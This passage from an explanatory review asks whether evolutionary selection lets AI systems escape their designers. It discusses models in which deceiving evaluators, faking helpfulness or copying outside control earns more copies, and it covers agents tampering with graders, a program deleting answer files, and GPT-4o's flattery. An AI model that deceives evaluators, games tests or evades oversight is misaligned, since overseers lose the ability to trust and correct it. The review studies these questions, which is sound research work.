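It also fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then have more offspring than all the earlier locked copies combined. If only 10 per cent of these offspring are locked copies, nearly 90 per cent may be useless, and this can happen again whenever a much fitter program appears. Average fitness can rise without limit while most of the population is useless. Since people set fitness in this model, they could prevent this by capping the computing power that any program's descendants receive.

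### When deception earns copies

Harris next considers programs whose evaluators reward them partly for being deceptive. Each program has a level of capability and a level of deception, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes. The two traits pass to successors independently, so a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

If copies are locked and fitness has an upper limit, capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable levels. By the earlier theorem, total fitness must approach its maximum. Since total fitness is the sum of capability and deception, both must approach their maximums too.

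Suppose four programs start out equally common, each with a capability of 2 or 3 and a deception of 0 or 1, and all make only locked copies. After t generations, each program's abundance is proportional to its fitness raised to the power t.

| Capability | Deception | Fitness | Share at start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
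| 2 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 66.4% | 89.8% |

Deceptive programs grow from half the population to 82 per cent after five generations and about 95 per cent after ten. The share of more capable programs grows just as much, so average capability rises from 2.5 to 2.95.

Whether the designers end up worse off depends on how much deception harms them. If a point of deception harms them exactly as much as a point of capability helps them, the gains and losses cancel, and average usefulness stays at 2. If it does twice as much harm, average usefulness falls from 1.5 to about 1.05. If a point of deception harms them less than a point of capability helps them, the population becomes both more useful and more deceptive.

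Whether capability and deception are independent also matters. Suppose deception used so many of a program's resources that no program could have both a capability of 3 and a deception of 1, and added only half a point of fitness. The deceptive program's share would then fall from a third to about 14 per cent after ten generations.

The result also assumes that deception leads to more copies. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies this of deployed language models, since their future copying doesn't depend on how well they deceive anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. This objection challenges only the theorem's application to language models. It is convincing for a finished model whose ratings have no effect on what the company builds next,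 but weaker if the company uses people's ratings to choose which version to develop further, because a version that misleads the raters could then have more descendants.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests that people could base reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task instead of their own judgement. Misleading people would then give a program no reproductive advantage. In the example, the more capable programs would reach 88 per cent after five generations and 98 per cent after ten. They would spread faster than before because programs would no longer receive computing power for misleading people. Deceptive programs would stay at 50 per cent, since nothing would select against them.

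Harris acknowledges that objective tests also have loopholes. His proof assumes only that deception adds to fitness and passes to successors independently of capability. If we replace deception with exploiting a flaw in an automated test, the same proof shows that selection will maximise that exploitation. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files exploited such a flaw.

A more recent case involved about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in summer 2026. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They caution that this doesn't show how the agents acquired the behaviour, so it isn't evidence that selection produced it. The case does show that agents can still have opportunities to cheat without human judges.

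Objective tests therefore work best for tasks that are hard to fake, like Avida's EQU. For a goal like good medical advice, an automated test has to rely on a proxy, so designers would be replacing one weakness with another.

Designers can also revise their tests. Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that hold collections of beliefs in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each belief has a test score and a true value. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Even when the correlation between score and value was 0.8, about one in ten beliefs was deceptive at the start, and the number that took hold varied from run to run.

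Improving the evaluators over time lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, which supplied new beliefs, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points but not to zero, true value rose, and test scores hardly changed. He didn't test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

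### What the theorems leave out

In Harris's model, AI systems don't communicate, form alliances or merge their code. They also can't change how they design successors in response to what other systems or people do. Communication could help systems mislead evaluators together, but it could also let one system expose another.

People in the model also never revise the fitness they assign to each program, even as deceptive programs take over. The deception theorem therefore describes designers who never correct their criterion, whereas Blackmore's claim also has to cover those who do. Because people always allocate the computing power, the model can't show what would happen if programs obtained it for themselves.

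The equation also tracks average abundances, so it ignores the chance that the best program dies out before it leaves a locked copy.

Even so, the theorems count against inevitability. Programs in the model copy, vary and compete indefinitely, yet the designers' goals persist if fitness has a limit, some copies are locked, usefulness doesn't include unlimited harm, and the fittest programs are the ones the designers want. If misleading the designers earns extra copies, the same equations predict that deception will spread. Copying, variation and selection therefore don't determine on their own whether the designers' goals persist. A failure to meet the favourable conditions would need a separate explanation, though the theorems don't show that any company can meet them.

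### Models in which people respond

Other models cover behaviour that uses up an AI system's resources but gets it something from people. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, copies reproduce only if they do what the environment rewards, which is completing a task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. A lineage whose copies always complete the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience. The fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent obey the rule. If each successful copy leaves two offspring, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run, while one that splits its copies equally doesn't grow.

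Selection preserves obedience about as often as the environment rewards it. If the environment never rewards breaking a particular rule, the best strategy is never to break it. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can produce bad behaviour as effectively as a well-designed one produces good behaviour.

Samuel Butler's 1863 letter also suggested that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and conclude that it is "neither an inevitability nor an impossibility". They ask when AI systems evolve to benefit people in general, which may differ from what a designer wants. But the reasoning applies to any behaviour that would otherwise put a system at a disadvantage, provided people can recognise and reward it.

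In one model, a failure occasionally hits every copy in a lineage at once, perhaps because they share a fault, and people then restore some of them. Suppose failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping people uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, and people restore only the helpful copies. If the lineage can't repair itself, it grows fastest when half its copies help people, because a lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure.

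Dependence on people does not by itself keep copies helpful. If people restore copies without regard to how they behaved, helping brings no advantage and selection eliminates it, even if helping makes everyone richer. The incentive to help also weakens when copies can repair themselves. If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping reduces reproduction by 10 per cent, selection stops favouring any help once a lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, however accurately people choose which copies to restore. But people can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for the reproduction lost by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps.

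Lo and Zhao also examine penalties. Evaluators reduce the copying of any system they judge to be self-serving, but they misjudge 10 per cent of systems. A system can fool them every time, which reduces its growth by 15 per cent, or copy itself outside their control, which reduces its growth by 20 per cent. The table shows how fast each type grows, with an unpenalised self-serving system set at 1.

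| Penalty | Self-serving | Genuinely helpful | Fakes helpfulness | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuine help wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Heavier penalties favour faking, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never catch the fakes. If evaluators misjudged only 5 per cent of systems and everything else stayed the same, genuine help would win at any penalty above about 11 per cent, including a complete ban on copying.

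Once the penalties end, helpful systems can quickly become rarer relative to self-serving ones. Suppose helpful systems leave 5 per cent fewer copies per generation and people no longer favour them in any way. After 50 generations of AI systems, which might take a single human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-serving systems falls to about 8 per cent of what it was. If people keep rewarding help, the population instead settles at the level of help the rewards favour, provided that systems that helpful still exist. Lo and Zhao regard all these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the underlying quantities are hard to estimate.

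The time available to correct a mistake depends on how fast the systems adapt. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on inherited behaviour. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also improve that behaviour by learning. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Faster adaptation helps designers whose criterion is right, but if it is wrong, they have less time to notice before the population has adapted to it.

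## Does competition between developers breed selfish AI systems or obedient ones?

Most of the mathematical models treat people as a single group that decides how many copies each AI system gets. In practice developers compete, and a company that would rather release a cautious product may lose its customers to a rival that releases sooner. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. In *The selfish machine*, Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that people are breeding AI systems much as they bred dogs, and that breeders who want docile animals generally get them.

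### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, will probably be selfish.

He thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because armies, companies and private users need different things, and because a group of different models usually makes better decisions than one model. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Some systems will also spread further than others because they are useful, merely seem useful, or are hard to switch off.

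The premise that natural selection will dominate rests on competition. In the scenario Hendrycks describes, a company at first checks everything its AI system produces. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with a broad request, such as one for a new marketing campaign based on past successes, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. War adds to the pressure, because a government that expects certain defeat unless it gives its weapons more autonomy may accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them.

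Competition also affects which agents companies choose. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous agent to do better. That depends on how often people catch it. Suppose a law-abiding agent leaves one copy per round and a law-breaking agent leaves 1.05, but customers delete every law-breaking copy they catch. The law-breaker then spreads only if customers catch fewer than about 4.8 per cent of its copies. If they delete only half the copies they catch, the threshold rises to about 9.5 per cent. Hendrycks explains how unscrupulous agents could spread, but without figures of this kind he does not show that they would.

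His historical evidence is that developers have already given up a lot of control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance, but weaker evidence that their products have become less obedient, since a modern language model can follow far more kinds of instruction than Deep Blue could.

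### A system can be selfish and obedient

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, so a system can be selfish without intending to be. A selfish system acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. He compares such systems to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner.

His examples are broad. They include a system that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to stop, one so charming that people object to switching it off, and one that leaves people jobless by automating their work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

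A program that replaces forty warehouse workers on its owner's orders is selfish by this definition, even though it is obedient. Hendrycks is concerned with humanity's control over its future, and such programs may well reduce that control, but their designers still get what they wanted. Only some of his examples, chiefly deception and resistance to being switched off, involve a product spreading against its designers' interests.

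### Why he expects no altruism towards people

Animals often help one another, so Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might evolve to help people. He reviews the usual biological explanations of altruism and doubts that any would apply.

Animals may help others that return the favour or reward a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks this would lead AI systems to help people only while people had something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. A gene for doing so can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related it is, exceeds the harm to the helper. AI systems have far more information in common with one another than with people, so he expects this mechanism to make them favour their own kind.

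Groups whose members cooperate may also defeat groups whose members don't. But if people contribute nothing, a group of only AI systems should do better than a mixed one. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about trade in a lecture also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024). He expects AI systems to gain less from trading with people as they outgrow them.

More intelligent systems might instead become moral through reasoning, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them. A system that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace people with beings that produce more pleasure from the same resources.

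All this concerns systems that no longer need people. As long as a company decides which models to copy, a model can evolve to be helpful without being altruistic, as sheepdogs did. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense while people can benefit AI systems. How long people can do so depends partly on who controls the copying.

He doesn't regard the outcome as fixed, and proposes several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses:

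- **Better objectives.** A system could simulate a parliament whose members represent different moral views, and act on its decisions.
- **Internal checks.** An "artificial conscience" could block harmful actions, while other programs inspect a model's inner workings for signs of deception.
- **Institutions.** Cooperating AI systems, with human help, could restrain any system that tried to seize power. Governments could regulate AI development.

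He also recommends more safety research, withholding rights from AI systems for several decades, and international cooperation to remove the competitive pressure itself.

### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen says he doesn't understand why Hendrycks finds his own argument so convincing. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen thinks a claim like that needs a formal model of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists build all the time.

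Cowen wants the model to include two ideas, one of which is that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. People already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and he doubts that most people want ruthless assistants.

The other idea comes from the economics of contracts between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it but may prefer to shirk. If the agent doesn't mind risk, a suitable contract may give the principal the best possible result. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk too much but often still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which is again a form of selection.

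Hendrycks's own example of web browsers supports Cowen's point about pleasing people. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, yet people left it for Chrome because Chrome worked better. The idea of contracts is harder to apply, because a contract works only if the principal can observe the results and the agent responds to the payment, and it isn't obvious what would count as payment for a language model. The closest equivalent is probably being copied and developed further.

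The 2026 models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao have since supplied part of what Cowen asked for, because in them people decide which systems to favour. Whether helpful systems win in these models depends largely on whether people can tell real help from a convincing imitation.

### Where AI development sits in a Darwinian space

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes dog breeding, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces in the wild.

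They explain the difference using what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space. Populations can meet the minimal conditions to different degrees and in different ways, so he places them along several dimensions. Typical wild animals and plants are close to the textbook case of natural selection. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but don't mutate. Empires are marginal because a successful empire grows without producing offspring.

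One dimension is how smooth the "fitness landscape" is. This landscape is a map on which each point is a possible design and the height of the ground is that design's fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design usually makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can climb gradually. Ordinary machine code has a very rugged landscape, because almost any random change breaks the program.

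The table compares AI development with a typical wild population. Godfrey-Smith's list includes the first five dimensions, and Boudry and Friederich also discuss the other two.

| Dimension | Typical wild population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | Exact for files, looser when developers imitate a design |
| Supply of variation | Mutation and sexual reproduction | Mostly deliberate changes |
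| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Varies, but engineers can jump to a distant design |
| How far success depends on a variant's own traits | Largely | Partly, since marketing and distribution also matter |
| How far one variant's success reduces another's | Often strongly | Strongly when products compete for the same customers |
| Route of inheritance | Mostly from parent to offspring | Developers also borrow from rivals |
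| Guidance by intelligent agents | None | People influence both the changes and the choice of survivors |

Boudry and Friederich consider guidance the most important difference, especially in choosing which variants survive. A breeder who decides which variants reproduce can steer the population even if variation is random.

The other dimensions are much less useful for predicting whether designers will get what they want. For example, Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, but borrowing can also spread a harmful trait faster. Hendrycks mentions companies that imitated TikTok and pushed addictive short clips on their users.

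### The domestication argument

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to launch, change or abandon. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Even when developers use genetic algorithms, people still make these decisions.

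Dog breeders have used this control to select many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Competition to reproduce can be as ruthless among dogs as among wolves, but the meek dogs win. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit in much the same way.

*The selfish machine* stresses that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for their ability to kill will get deadly ones. In his essay of the same title about the paper, Boudry argues that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that ignore their makers' orders.

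The essay admits that breeding has limits. Dogs still bite and disobey after thousands of years of domestication, and sheep still struggle when someone tries to kill them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so developers may have less to overcome. But language models learn from text by people, who have a survival instinct and often write about it.

Hendrycks had already considered the distinction between breeding and natural selection in an appendix and rejected it as unhelpful. He argues that people who select AI systems mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. This is a strong reason to doubt that companies will choose the safest systems, but a much weaker reason to expect disobedient ones, because a company under competitive pressure still needs products that do what it wants.

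### Can selection favour deception?

Developers can select only for behaviour they can observe. Hendrycks compares deceptive AI systems to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced their emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. An AI system that recognised a safety test could likewise behave well until its release.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection risks being circular, since a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some. They add that for natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers effectively countering it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

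Ofria's Avida programs weaken this reply, because they evolved to look slow during his test without having any motives to conceal. Deceptive behaviour can therefore evolve without prior selfishness. But looking slow let those programs keep copying themselves quickly, whereas disobedience helps a commercial model spread only if it brings some advantage, such as better ratings from people who haven't noticed the disobedience.

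### Does a ruthless market reward safety?

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition need not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

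Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as an example of successful regulation. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years, under a regulator that must approve new aircraft before they enter service. Boudry and Friederich partly credit regulation too. So both sides can agree that competition improves safety when companies lose customers or face legal penalties for dangerous products.

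AI may be harder to regulate in this way. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause many unrelated kinds of harm. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models. Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing about DNA. They acknowledge that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

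Another weakness of the comparison is that passengers hear about plane crashes and want to avoid them, but users may not notice when an AI system flatters them. They may prefer that system to a more honest one.

### What buyers have rewarded so far

The clearest example of this is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more flattering, and the model also encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

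The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that training on human approval could produce this kind of flattery. But OpenAI noticed the problem and began withdrawing the update three days after its release, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

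OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its next major model, GPT-5, had cut the share of flattering replies in the company's own tests from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. Customers' preferences kept the older model available for a while, but OpenAI still removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

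Competition for an audience can also encourage dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, from October 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. But language models played the audiences, so the figures may not carry over to a real market.

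These results suggest that the market selects for pleasing people more reliably than for serving them well. They are not evidence that AI systems want to dominate anyone, and a flattering model may even be too obedient. Flattery may satisfy a company that cares only about repeat custom, but this selection works against a company that wants to give honest advice. Boudry's examples from February 2025 show the opposite pressure. Companies hurried to correct chatbots that behaved dangerously, and some models became so cautious that users found them boring.

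### What each side concedes

Hendrycks allows that altruistic AI systems might be the fittest, or that people might always control which systems are fittest, though he considers both unlikely by default. He also thinks exceptional international coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on. In the lecture, he calls some degree of misalignment inevitable but doesn't think every degree would lead to disaster. This is a much weaker claim than saying that products must evolve for their own spread whatever their designers do.

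Boudry and Friederich concede that nobody can predict which regulations and customer preferences will shape future systems. Boudry also accepts that companies racing each other may release dangerous and untested products. They still differ about the wider risk. Friederich is less worried than before that evolution will produce selfish AI, but he remains concerned about other dangers. Boudry now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

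They also argue that AI systems that took charge of their own improvement would probably plan their evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That may be true, but the original designers' goals could disappear just as completely if an AI system chose the selection criterion.

Boudry and Friederich's most important concession to Hendrycks is that AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off, if they varied and competed for computing power or money over many generations. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry again says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He finds the same distinction in a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The domestication argument therefore holds only while designers, or people who share their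 aims, decide which systems get copied.

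## Are digital products already evolving outside their makers' control?

Social media posts, downloadable AI models, chatbot personas and computer viruses all spread on a large scale, and their makers often have little influence over which ones succeed. If designers are losing control of their products through evolution, these are the most likely places to see it. For each, we need to know what gets copied, where new versions come from, what determines which versions spread, and who benefits.

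### Posts that a ranking algorithm promotes

A social media feed both selects and copies posts, whereas Blackmore's search engines select pages without copying them. Each time the platform's ranking program puts a post in someone else's feed, it makes another copy, and people who see the post may share it or write something similar. The program ranks posts by how likely each user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a tweet, sharing it, or staying on it for at least two minutes.

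In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what this rule selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and recorded, through each person's browser, the first ten tweets the program had picked for them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, which is what a feed in date order would have shown. The participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

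The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the date-ordered one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the tweets in the date-ordered feed varied. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked feed compared with date order |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
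| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The program therefore favoured angry and partisan tweets, and users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less. This doesn't mean Twitter had lost control of it. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which means more advertising revenue. The feed therefore benefited Twitter, and it also benefited the tweets that provoked reactions, in that more people saw them. Users gained little, and were slightly worse off when it came to political tweets.

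One possible remedy is to ask people what they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same.

A newer audit found a similar gap between what people value and what the program promotes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared them with the users' stated values. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), posts from accounts the users followed scored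 0.30, while the values the program promoted from among those posts scored −0.15.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible for the gap. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A post that annoys people into arguing could therefore reach more people, who also argue with it. The researchers haven't tested whether replies cause the gap, and their evidence on people's own reactions comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 users. The gap was wider for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

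On TikTok, users have even less influence over what they see, because the program chooses almost everything in the main feed. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up fake accounts, first showed each one Democratic or Republican videos, and then collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The two kinds of account consistently received different mixtures of partisan content, and the difference was asymmetric. We can't tell from these results whether anyone at TikTok intended this.

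Posts that get no reaction hardly spread at all. In early 2023, according to Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Twitter's program cut the exposure of tweets without any likes by about 88 per cent. (Some of this may run the other way, since few people can like a tweet that the program has buried.)

All these studies measure selection, but evolution also requires variation, and a shared post is usually an exact copy. For posts to evolve, successful ones must influence what people write next. Milli and colleagues point out that users may learn to produce whatever the program rewards, which would eventually make even the date-ordered feed angrier. Their snapshot of each feed couldn't measure this. If this happens, people create the variation. They also supply the likes and replies that the program learns from, and the company decides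 how much each one counts.

A language model that wrote posts and adjusted them according to readers' responses would replace the human writer. El and Zou trained models to please an audience in roughly this way, but the audience was simulated.

### Families of open AI models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and publish the result. The main website for this is Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on the 1.86 million models then on the site and traced their family trees where developers had recorded a parent model.

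One family tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Other families on the site are much larger, and a few go back nearly 40 generations.

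The researchers measured inheritance by comparing the models' labels, which list details such as licence, supported languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random, as expected if offspring inherit traits from their parents. But siblings generally resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation can't explain.

Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of its offspring changes ten, so each shares 90 with the parent. If the changes are random, two siblings share only about 81 traits, because they have usually changed different ones. If both make the same ten changes, they share all 100. Laufer and colleagues found that developers who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in the same direction, which is closer to the second case.

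The licence changed in about 15 per cent of the 320,065 cases in which the researchers could compare a parent with its offspring. If these changes were random, about as many would go one way as the other. Instead, the researchers could order the twenty most common licences so that 84 per cent of the changes among them went the same way, mostly from restrictive licences to more permissive ones.

Other labels changed in a consistent direction. Original models often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list only a few, usually including English. An offspring's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of descendants have documentation marked as automatically generated.

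The change in licences matters most for control, because a licence sets out what the original developer wants. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on an altered version to include the same terms, which prohibit uses such as making pornography. When descendants of these models are labelled with a different licence, it is most often one of two standard licences that contain no such terms, quite possibly in breach of Google's agreement.

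These licence changes aren't yet evidence of selection, even though they seem to depart from the designer's wishes as the product spreads. In the Price equation, a change between parent and offspring belongs to the second term, biased inheritance. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences have more descendants *because* of those licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. That is a plausible reason for changing the licence, but it doesn't show whether the change makes a model spread further.

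The labels also describe the models imperfectly. A model labeled only as English may still answer well in French. Some of the trends may come from the website or from the software that developers use. For example, documentation may have become shorter because a popular fine-tuning tool writes it for them. The study also misses any family tie that a developer didn't record.

People choose which model to adapt, how to change it and whether to publish the result. Hugging Face influences the first choice by ranking models with a "trending" score, so a program does some of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding still fits, except that there are thousands of breeders and the original developer is only one of them. The other breeders get models that suit their needs, while the original developer gets wider use of its work but can't recall the copies and may struggle to enforce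 its terms.

### Personas that users pass on

In 2025 some people began posting instructions for getting a chatbot to take on a particular kind of character. Adele Lopez (2025) reports in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that she searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found many people who believed they had "awakened" the AI they were talking to. Most had been using ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The chatbot had taken on a persona with its own manner, and it wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas".

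Two kinds of text helped these personas spread. Users posted short prompts, known as seeds, to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Longer records, which Lopez calls spores, described a particular persona in enough detail for people to recreate it later. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also started forums and websites for their personas, and some wanted their posts to end up in the training data of future models.

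If this is evolution, the text is the replicator. Users and chatbots both change it, often together. Its spread depends on criteria OpenAI didn't design: whether a user posts it, whether moderators leave it up, and whether a model responds to it as intended.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, and she thinks most of them do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. But she says that many cases seem harmless and that the effects range from preventing suicide to causing it.

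However, her evidence for the basic pattern is weak. She searched by hand, gives no count of cases and had no comparison group of ordinary users. She was also bound to find mostly people who spread their personas, because she searched public posts and people who talk to a persona privately leave nothing on Reddit. She did not measure whether people copied some seeds more than others because of what the seeds contained, which she would need to do to support a claim about selection.

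The personas may not even inherit their traits. Lopez says the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own insights. This suggests that many personas resemble one another because they come from the same model, not because one descends from another. Similarly, people copying Sperber's crooked star correct it because they already know what a star looks like.

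The timing supports this explanation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge in early April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. An update that reached many users at once is a simpler explanation for the surge than spread from person to person, although that can also appear to take off suddenly. The phenomenon then subsided in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. So the spread probably depended heavily on OpenAI's decisions, even if OpenAI didn't intend it.

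One commenter on the post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who post strange text on behalf of a conscious being they believe is in trouble are acting out of misguided kindness, and that their belief explains the spread. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Another commenter found that view of religion illuminating, and argued that claims of consciousness would help a persona spread whether or not they were true. Lopez replied that an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite.

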